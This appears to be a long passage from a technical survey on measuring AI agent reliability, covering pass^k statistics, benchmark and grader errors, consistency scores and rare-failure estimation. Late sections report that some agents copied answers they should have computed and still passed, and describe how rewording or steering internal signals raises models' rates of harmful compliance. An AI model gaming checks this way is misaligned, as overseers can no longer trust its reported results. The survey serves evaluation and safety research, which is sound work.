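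Under the model, the chance of k successes in a row on a task of length t is S(t)^k, which equals S(kt). Completing a ten-minute task correctly eight times in a row is therefore as likely as completing one 80-minute task correctly.

The formula assumes that a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, that every minute is equally risky, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real tasks violate all three assumptions to some degree. The average success rate also falls more slowly than the formula predicts if some tasks have a much lower hazard rate than others, because the agent keeps succeeding at the easy tasks after it has started failing most of the hard ones.

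Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how success changes with length. They tested 10 open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided into four groups by how long a person would take. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, the average pass@1 across models was:

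| Time a person would need | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Success rates fell at first as tasks got longer and then levelled off, which a constant hazard (failure rate) per minute of human working time can't explain. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of the shortest tasks, which took humans up to five minutes. Even if all of those took the full five minutes, a constant hazard would imply a success rate of at most 17% on tasks of two hours or more, but the actual rate was 79.8%.

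Human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The average score for software tasks, on a 0-to-1 scale with partial credit, fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while the average for document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

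Task length also affects some models more than others. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equal on the shortest tasks, at 75% and 76%, but scored 55% and 34% on the longest. A benchmark of short tasks would not have shown this difference.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. They write that pass^k would equal p^k if repeated runs were independent, and that their data violate this. However, they compare tasks of different lengths, not repeated runs of the same task. They raise a model's average on short tasks to a power that allows for the greater length of longer tasks, then compare the result with its average on those longer tasks. For Qwen3 30B, they assume that the 30-to-120-minute tasks are four times as long as the shortest ones. This predicts a score of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model scored 22%.

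In the same calculation for all ten models, however, eight scored higher on the 30-to-120-minute tasks than predicted, including Mistral 24B with 63% against a predicted 30%. Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air scored lower. On the 5-to-30-minute tasks, assuming twice the length, six of the ten scored lower than predicted. The result depends heavily on the assumed length, and the longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. The data therefore don't establish that success generally falls faster than the constant-hazard model predicts.

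Differences in difficulty between tasks raise pass^3 above the cube of the average score even when runs are independent, so comparing the two would not show whether one run affects another. These differences can also explain the gap between 47.5% and 0.03% for Claude Opus 5, so that gap is not evidence of dependence between runs.

Errors that tend to occur together normally make it more likely that every step succeeds, although Khanal and colleagues claim the opposite. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed in 81% of runs when the failures are independent, and in 90% when they always happen together. A confused agent can still do worse on a long task, but that would be because it makes more mistakes or recovers from fewer of them.

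Their variance measure needs similar care. They divide the variance of scores on long tasks by the variance on short ones, and interpret the best models' high ratios as a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result with average m is m(1 − m), which is largest at 50%. Variance therefore rises when a strong model's average drops from 91% on short tasks to 73% on long ones, and falls when a weak model's average drops from 18% to 5%. For most of the ten models, this formula gives a ratio close to the published one, so the ratio adds little information beyond the average scores.

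### Errors by the agent, the simulated user or the grader

A failed database check doesn't show whether the agent, the answer key or the simulated customer caused the failure. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that makes no mistakes fails every trial, so the task looks beyond its ability. If the simulated customer occasionally gives a wrong order number, the same agent fails some trials and looks unreliable. A check can also pass a run in which the agent broke the rules. In τ-bench, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it violates the policy but still leaves the database in the correct state.

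Even popular benchmarks can contain many faulty tasks. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Old pass^k scores on those tasks are therefore weak evidence about the agents.

Testing many models helps identify tasks that are impossible to pass. In Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed are possible to pass. A pass doesn't prove that a task's answer key is right, since an agent can match a wrong key by making the same mistake. Li and colleagues reviewed every task by hand and left out those with more than one defensible outcome, which makes wrong keys less likely but also makes the benchmark less ambiguous than real work.

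Occasional errors by a simulated user barely affect pass@1 but can have a large effect on pass^k. For *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 194 conversations from the bank tasks. In four of them, about 2%, the simulated customer made a mistake that could have prevented even a correct agent from succeeding. If such mistakes occurred at random in 2% of trials, they would affect at least one of four trials 8% of the time and at least one of 20 trials about a third of the time.

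In a larger check of their simulated user, Li and colleagues had two language models examine 19,390 of its messages for invented or contradictory facts that mattered to the task. The models flagged 6.3%. Two people then reviewed a sample and agreed with the models on all 60 approved messages but only about half of the 60 flagged ones, so the true rate is probably lower than 6.3%. The audit covered messages rather than failed trials, so it doesn't show how many failures the simulated user caused.

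The share of messages flagged also varied by agent, from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 24% with GPT-5.2. All agents used the same simulator, but they asked it different questions, and the simulator may make up details when an agent asks for ones the simulated user doesn't have. Using one simulator for all agents therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors affect them equally.

Technical faults have the same effect as simulator errors, because Li and colleagues count a crash or a failed connection as a failed trial. Of the 9,157 conversations they audited, 63 (0.7%) ended in a technical error. At that rate, an agent that never made a mistake would still fail at least one of 20 trials on 13% of tasks. In an early test by Khanal and colleagues, three models used up their free daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which instead raised their apparent scores by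 up to 15%.

Language models that grade the work add errors too. Each question about code in *SWE Atlas* has about ten criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of criteria at random, a perfect answer would pass about 90% of the time, and three perfect answers would all pass about 74% of the time. The real error rate may be lower, and some errors will repeat on every trial, but a strict checklist magnifies the judge's small errors just as pass^k magnifies the agent's.

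Even a simulated user that makes no mistakes can behave differently from a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how differently the two behave on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated user in Thinkingbox is always patient, never changes its goal and is instructed not to invent facts, so a pass^20 from Thinkingbox measures how consistently an agent serves cooperative users. People who misremember an order number or lose patience would probably make the agent's results vary more.

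To find out how much of a low pass^k is the agent's fault, an evaluator can start with the tasks that the agent nearly always passes. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, only one failure keeps it from a perfect record, and someone can read that conversation in a few minutes. If the simulated customer gave the wrong name or the connection failed, the agent did nothing wrong on that task. To check failures on tasks that the agent never passes, an expert has to solve each task and compare the result with the answer key.

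## Tests that repeat runs and vary the question

Rerunning one question shows whether an agent's results vary by chance, but not whether they depend on the wording. An evaluator can check both with a crossed design, which means writing several variants of each question and running each variant several times.

Suppose two refund agents each receive four wordings of one request, four times each. The table counts their successes:

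| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Agent Y | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Both agents succeed in 12 of 16 runs. If the evaluator had run wording 1 sixteen times, Y would have looked perfect. Running sixteen different wordings once each might have given both agents a success rate of about 75%, with no way to tell whether a failure came from the wording or from chance. The full grid shows that all four of Y's failures were on the same wording, which would happen only 0.2% of the time if four failures fell at random among 16 runs.

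The repeats are mainly useful for this kind of diagnosis. To estimate the average success rate, it is better to spend the same runs on more wordings, just as new inputs are better than repeats. With M questions, V variants of each and R runs of each variant, the variance of the average is

(B + (W + E/R)/V) / M

where B is the variance between questions, W the variance between variants of the same question, and E the variance from output randomness.

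### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test 18 models on 544 easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variations. A variation may change the wording, the objects or the layout, so it is often a new question that needs the same skill, rather than a paraphrase. The models had no web search or other tools, so tool failures could not have caused their errors.

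The strictest score is family pass^4, which credits a model for a family only if 16 answers are all correct, from four runs on each of the four questions (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models answered each question six times, and there are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If Kelly and colleagues averaged over these choices, as the standard estimate does, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 would cut the credit from 1 to one third.

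The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. On family pass^4, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

These scores are lower than pass@1 but much higher than they would be if errors were independent and equally likely on every question. In that case, Astra, with a pass@1 of 97.8%, would get all 16 answers right in 0.978^16, or 70%, of families. A pass@1 of 96% would give 52%, and one of 98% would give 72%. All five leaders did better than these rates, so their errors must be concentrated on some of the questions.

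Astra's two scores don't show whether its errors depend on the exact question. If it always failed one question in each of ten families and never failed elsewhere, its pass@1 would be 98.2% and its family pass^4 92.6%. If it instead had a 70% chance of answering each question in ten families correctly and was otherwise perfect, the scores would be almost the same, at 97.8% and 92.7%. A retry would help only with the second pattern. Astra's perfect family pass@4 doesn't rule out the first pattern if one right answer anywhere in a family earns the credit. Pass^4 on single questions, which Kelly and colleagues also measured, would distinguish the two patterns, since it would be about 98% with the first and 94% with the second.

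Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the confidence intervals come from resampling whole families 10,000 times, which accounts for related errors within a family. With only 136 families, the standard error of Astra's 92.4% can be as large as 2.3 points. Its 12-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is probably real, but a lead of two or three points could easily be luck.

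Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Of the 544 questions, 316 (58%) include images. If perception errors occurred only on those questions, the models were wrong at least 1.9 times as often on questions with images as on text-only questions.

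Kelly and colleagues also let models reason for longer, which helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, possibly because the extra reasoning starts from the model's first reading of the image. If the model has counted five mugs where there are four, reasoning further from that count won't correct it.

### Questions that models had already failed

The exam's error rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models get wrong. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate seed four times on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The seed also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and so easy that a model's failure would look absurd.

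This filter strongly favours difficult questions. If each of the 20 answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, the filter keeps the seed 99% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it keeps the seed 18% of the time, and at 0.1%, 2% of the time. If models almost never miss most everyday questions, the exam leaves most of them out. A company therefore can't conclude from Astra's score that its customers will get wrong answers to one in every 45 easy questions.

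The filter could also affect comparisons between companies. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, a question that only Google's models tend to get wrong had more chances to pass the filter than one that only OpenAI's tend to get wrong. This may give OpenAI's newer models a small advantage, though how much of their lead it explains is unclear. The seeds may also be harder than their variations, if the variations didn't go through the same filter.

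The selection is reasonable because Kelly and colleagues wanted to find weak spots, and a random sample of easy questions would contain very few failures. A public contest alongside the exam offers $50,000 in prizes for more everyday questions that current models get wrong. New editions built from such questions will be hard for the models of their time, so a lower score on a later edition would not show that models had become less reliable.

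The human results are a weaker benchmark than the exam's name suggests. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models all scored higher on a single try. If the average covers exactly those answers, one rater was wrong on about 37% of the seeds. A person with a 90.8% chance on every question would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster on certain questions too, so the real rate could be much higher, but single attempts don't measure how consistent a person would be.

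### Separate scores for reruns and rewording

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports separate scores for how rerunning a task and rewording it affect agents. Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University released it in February 2026 and published the final version later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 tasks left in the airline part of τ-bench after they removed 24 faulty ones.

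The researchers ran every task five times without changes to measure consistency. To measure robustness to rewording, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. The rewording score is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. They calculated similar ratios for runs with simulated tool failures and for runs with changed data formats.

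Most models scored close to the maximum on tool failures and data formats, but they differed widely on rewording. The newest models were generally only modestly better with paraphrases. The researchers found it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but not with different phrasing. This may be partly because a broken tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas nothing warns it when it misreads an instruction. GPT-4o may also have dropped a detail from some paraphrases, in which case a failure would not be the agent's fault.

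The rewording score can miss large effects on individual tasks. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail 20 tasks it used to pass and pass 20 it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same and it gets a perfect score. Capping the score at 1 introduces a smaller error in the other direction. When rewording has no effect, accuracy on the paraphrases will still be slightly higher or lower than on the originals by chance. The cap removes the increases but not the decreases, so the score will average a little below 1.

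### The outcome-consistency score

The outcome-consistency score for one task is

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

where p is the observed success rate over the five runs. A model's score is the average over all tasks. The right-hand side shows that this is a rescaled measure of output randomness: the variance p(1 − p) is divided by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtracted from 1. A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if half of them succeed.

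With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, for results that split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. On the 26 airline tasks, a single failure in an otherwise perfect set of five runs lowers a model's score by 0.025, so small differences on that benchmark are weak evidence. Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a true success probability of 0.5 scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because the observed variance is on average four fifths of the true variance. Multiplying the score's distance from 1 by 5/4 would correct this.

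Four readers found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, according to the final version, which doesn't describe the mistake. Consistency figures from the preprint are therefore worth checking against the final version before they are quoted. One appendix still describes dividing by the largest variance possible "at a given accuracy level", and says this separates inconsistency from ability. The final formula divides by 0.25 at every accuracy level, so it does not fully separate the two.

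### Whether smaller models are more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a page of the project's online dashboard, presents this explanation as a fact. But there is a simpler possibility, because a task that an agent always fails counts as fully consistent. Two invented models show the effect:

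| Success probabilities | pass@1 | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every task | 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0.5 on the other half | 75% | 0.50 | 52% |

The weaker model gets the higher consistency score, although it would almost never complete a task five times in a row. A model with an average success rate of m must score at least (2m − 1)², which is 0.64 when m is 10% and zero when m is 50%. As a weak model improves from 10% to 50%, its consistency score can therefore fall while its pass^5 rises.

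The GAIA results are compatible with this explanation. Most models' consistency rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three difficulty levels, rather than being lowest at the middle level as one might expect. The formula can produce either a rise or a fall. If a strong model's success rate on each task drops from 95% to 60% as tasks get harder, its results become more mixed and its consistency falls. A weak model's consistency rises if its success rate drops from 40% to 5%, because it then fails nearly every time.

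The test settings may also have favoured some of the smaller models. The researchers used temperature 0 where they could, but users can't set a temperature for reasoning models, so those ran with default settings. Comparing a small model without reasoning to a large reasoning model therefore partly compares greedy decoding to sampling. Overall, though, reasoning models did better on the combined reliability score, so this difference can't explain all the results.

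A fairer comparison would divide the output variance by m(1 − m), the maximum for a model with average success rate m, and subtract the result from 1. On that scale, the weaker model in the table scores 0 and the stronger one 0.33. Until someone compares the models this way, or by pass^5, the finding is not a good reason to expect a small model to be more dependable.

### Comparing rewording with rerunning

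Neither *Humanity's First Exam* nor the Princeton study directly shows whether repeating runs or varying the question matters more. Family pass^4 combines both effects in one number, and the Princeton study's consistency and rewording scores use different scales. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task, regardless of wording, would score 0.64 for consistency and about 1 for rewording.

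The chance that two runs disagree measures the effects of rerunning and rewording on the same scale. If one wording has success probability p₁ and another has p₂, one run of each will disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Averaged over the two wordings, the probability that two runs of the same wording disagree is lower by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². With success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, runs of the same wording disagree 34% of the time on average, and runs of different wordings 50% of the time. Rewording therefore adds 16 percentage points of disagreement, about half as much as rerunning alone produces. Anyone with several runs of each wording can do this calculation.

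Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, studied wording without any rerun variation. Their scoring method was deterministic, so repeating a prompt always gave the same answer. They gave language models multiple-choice questions in 16 versions, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They then measured how well one version shows which questions a model finds difficult. The reliability of this measurement, meaning the share of the variance between questions that isn't due to the particular version, was at most 0.65 for every model. At least 35% of the apparent variation in difficulty therefore came from the version. Averaging K versions raises a reliability of ρ to

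Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

so four versions would raise 0.65 to 0.88.

Averaging results across different prompts can hide a change in which model does better. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen2-1.5B won by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average of the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points. The drop in Llama's score when solved examples were added depended on their format, because it disappeared when Li and Ni presented them as earlier turns in a chat. They recommend averaging over details that nobody reports, such as the exact wording, and giving separate results for settings that people do report, such as the number of examples.

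Rewording prompts had a larger effect than rerunning them in both *How You Ask Matters!* and the experiment that slightly changed GPT-4o mini's prompts. Low temperatures make this result more likely because they reduce variation between runs. Rerunning may have a relatively larger effect for agents on long tasks, where it often changes the outcome by itself, as it did in Thinkingbox.

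## Rare failures and the assumption of independent trials

Some failures are so rare that neither rerunning a prompt nor rewording it will produce one. The evaluator then has to decide how much they can conclude from a test that found no failures.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the refund agent handles 20 requests and gets them all right. If its failure rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

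(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound on q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Twenty successes in 20, such as Claude Opus 5 had on 241 Thinkingbox tasks, are therefore weak evidence about any one task.

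To be likely to pass a long test, an agent has to be much more reliable than the bound the test sets. An agent that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, it can fail no more than about once in 285,000 trials.

A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, suggests a hypothetical rule that accepts a customer-support model only if the upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. A model would meet it with no serious failures in 119 conversations, or with one in 188. The evaluator has to choose the number of conversations in advance, because someone who restarts the test after every failure will eventually get a run without one.

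Measuring a rare failure rate takes many more trials than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth of that size takes about ten million trials.

### Many reruns of a few inputs

An evaluator could reach 30,000 trials by running ten inputs 3,000 times each. If no trial fails, the average failure rate on those ten inputs is probably below 1 in 10,000. For all other inputs, the result is little more informative than running ten inputs once each. Suppose a share f of all inputs always fails, as in system B. Ten randomly drawn inputs include none of the failing ones with probability (1 − f)^10, however many times each is rerun, and this probability stays above 5% until f reaches 26%.

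Kim and colleagues found that real failures can be concentrated in this way. They changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each, then tested three small models on them. In one problem, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures on this problem by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, were on versions where 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. With 84 golf balls, for example, it answered 12 instead of 24. An evaluator whose ten versions used other fractions could rerun them indefinitely and still miss most of the failures.

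Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong. The vote filters out one-off errors, so failures in single answers are probably less concentrated than the failures they counted.

### Two kinds of independence

The formulas in earlier sections assume that trials are independent given the input, meaning that once an input's success probability p is known, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the result of the next. If trials aren't independent, the chance of k successes in a row may not be p^k.

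When applied to all inputs, the rule of three requires independence across the whole test. This is a stronger condition, under which one result gives no information about any other even though p is unknown. Fresh inputs that are each run once can satisfy it. Repeated runs of the same input can't, because a failure suggests that the input is hard and so makes another failure on it more likely. Milletarì and Kundu accordingly list two assumptions: that runs are independent once the success probabilities are fixed, and that the success probabilities of different tasks are independent.

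The loss of information from reruns is easy to calculate. Two trials on the same randomly drawn input have a correlation r of Var(p) / (m(1 − m)), where m is the average success rate. For estimating m, M inputs with N trials each are worth

MN / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent trials. The formula also works for other groups of related trials. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. If they came from 100 users with 20 responses each, and responses to the same user had a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 417.

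Several things can break independence:

| Cause | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory or state | An earlier run has already refunded the order | Independence given the input |
| Silent model update | The provider changes the model halfway through the test | Independence given the input |
| Serving conditions | An overloaded server makes a series of runs time out | Independence given the input |
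| Related inputs | Twenty requests concern the same faulty product | Independence across the test |
| Common simulated user | The model that plays every customer tends to get dates wrong | Independence across the test |

The first three also break independence across the test. The simulated user's mistakes, by contrast, may be random from one trial to the next on any given input. But its tendencies affect many inputs at once, so adding inputs doesn't average them out.

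Dependence between trials usually makes a run without failures weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose an input always succeeds on half of all days but only half the time on other days, perhaps because the servers are busy. Its long-run failure rate is 25%, but twenty trials on a single day would still all succeed about 50% of the time, and the evaluator would conclude that the failure rate is below 14%. Twenty trials on 20 different days would all succeed only 0.3% of the time. Zhao recommends recording the order of the trials, what the tester reset between them, and which version of the service was running, so that an analyst can check for such patterns.

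### Repeats from one sitting

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, compared two rounds of repeated trials on overlapping tasks from Agents' Last Exam. This benchmark consists of long professional tasks, and a program scores each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. In one round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once and 12 every time. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in scores, so the 435 runs provided only as much information about the average score on similar tasks as about 105 independent runs would.

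On 22 of the 87 tasks (25%), the five runs didn't all get the same grade. In another round of five runs on 50 of the 87 tasks, grades differed on 23 (46%). Sediqin and colleagues selected the 50 at random within groups, so they expected grades to differ on about 13. They conclude that a verdict from five runs is only a sample.

The breakdown by the grade of each task's original run suggests another possible explanation:

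| Original grade | Varied in the 87-task round | Varied in the 50-task round |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Partial | 9 of 36 | 9 of 19 |
| Fail | 8 of 36 | 9 of 16 |

In each row, the two rounds have almost the same number of varied tasks, although the second round had far fewer partial and failed tasks. The average change in score on the varied tasks also matches to within 0.01 in every row. One would expect this if the 50 tasks included nearly all of those that had varied before. A random selection would almost never include so many of them, but two rounds with different results would also be unlikely to match this closely. Comparing the rounds task by task would show how much of the difference came from the choice of tasks.

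Gemini 3.6 Flash provides better evidence that results can differ between sittings. On 10 of the 50 tasks, its repeats all got the same grade, but the original run got a different one. In one case the original run got full marks and all five repeats got zero. If all six runs had been independent trials with the same probabilities, this pattern would have had at most a 6.7% chance of appearing on any given task, so it would have appeared on at most about three of the 50 on average. Something other than sampling probably changed between the original runs and the repeats. However, Sediqin and colleagues excluded runs with technical failures, so some tasks may have had fewer than five repeats, which would make the pattern more likely. The other four models had at most two such tasks each.

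The confidence interval from a single sitting doesn't account for differences between sittings. If the average score varies between sittings with variance D, then using S sittings adds D/S to the variance of the estimate, however many trials each one contains. Spreading five runs of each task over five days therefore predicts the next month's performance better than doing all five in one afternoon. One afternoon is enough to find which tasks have mixed results under fixed conditions.

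More recent models also have mixed results on repeated runs of the same task. Sediqin and colleagues examined five runs per task by five models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. In 68 of the 180 cases where a model passed a task on its first run, it failed at least one of the other four. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run and failed at least one later run on 21 of them.

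Sediqin and colleagues traced the answers in 21 passing runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam. In 10 of them, the agent had written down or copied an answer that it should have computed. An agent could pass this way on every trial, and pass^k would count the agent as reliable.

### Failures too rare to sample

Searching for bad inputs finds failures quickly but doesn't show how often those failures happen in use. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

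Importance sampling lets an evaluator estimate a failure rate from the search. The evaluator tests a mix of inputs in which failures are more common, then weights the results to correct for the difference. If a bad input is 1,000 times as common in the altered mix as in actual use, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often very small models at temperature 0 produce a particular rare next token on random inputs generated by a fixed recipe. They used about four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, which can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10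 from one of 10^−20.

Importance sampling did best, but it works only if it finds an input that produces the rare token. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that needs no such input. It splits the model's internal signals into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n real samples yield n² artificial ones. This method also did better than ordinary sampling.

For the rarest outputs, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no examples and returns zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Their alternative divides the problem into stages. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages, each passed by one in ten of the samples that reach it. Estimating six probabilities of about one in ten is much easier than estimating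 one in a million directly. Their method was often more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad, but recombination could still be the better choice when missing a danger was much worse than a false alarm.

For larger models, Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on their mathematics problems. Their program learned which names and numbers caused failures and tested those more often, which reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of up to 156. They found that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. However, the program needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few.

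*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied the staged approach to models the researchers could access only through prompts, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often a model writes an extremely long answer, in some cases with as few as 200 prompts. The prompts were artificial, randomly generated token sequences, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially with the generator used. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

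Other methods look for rare answers to one fixed prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift computation toward partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, on the grounds that events unseen in development can become prominent once enough people use a model.

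### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each test query, they measured the probability that a single answer would show an unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous chemical information. This probability is 1 − p if the behaviour counts as the failure.

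The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. For a query with probability P of the behaviour, Jones and colleagues calculate a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for the riskiest queries the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that a fraction 1/n of queries exceed, and a and b come from fitting the line to the ten queries. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a P of at least 0.0045%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 0.034%. Then −ln P falls from 10 to 8, and the line implies that it shrinks by the same factor, 0.8, with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query among 100,000 should therefore have a P of about 0.6%.

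Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

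To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. A smaller test used answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same population. This may be roughly true of ordinary customers, but not of people who change their queries after seeing what works. The forecasts also assume that the straight line continues beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, but a popular model answers billions of queries.

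In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer rather than that of a specific sentence. They altered a model's internal signals to make it more willing to comply, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

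Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each at temperature 0, and with 74% at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1. With that many samples, even if the judge wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests for a model that never complied. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, since it flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, but it may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others.

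Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%, though none of the 25 was meant as an attack. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they apparently divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would have been in both groups. Predicting the risk of new requests is probably harder.

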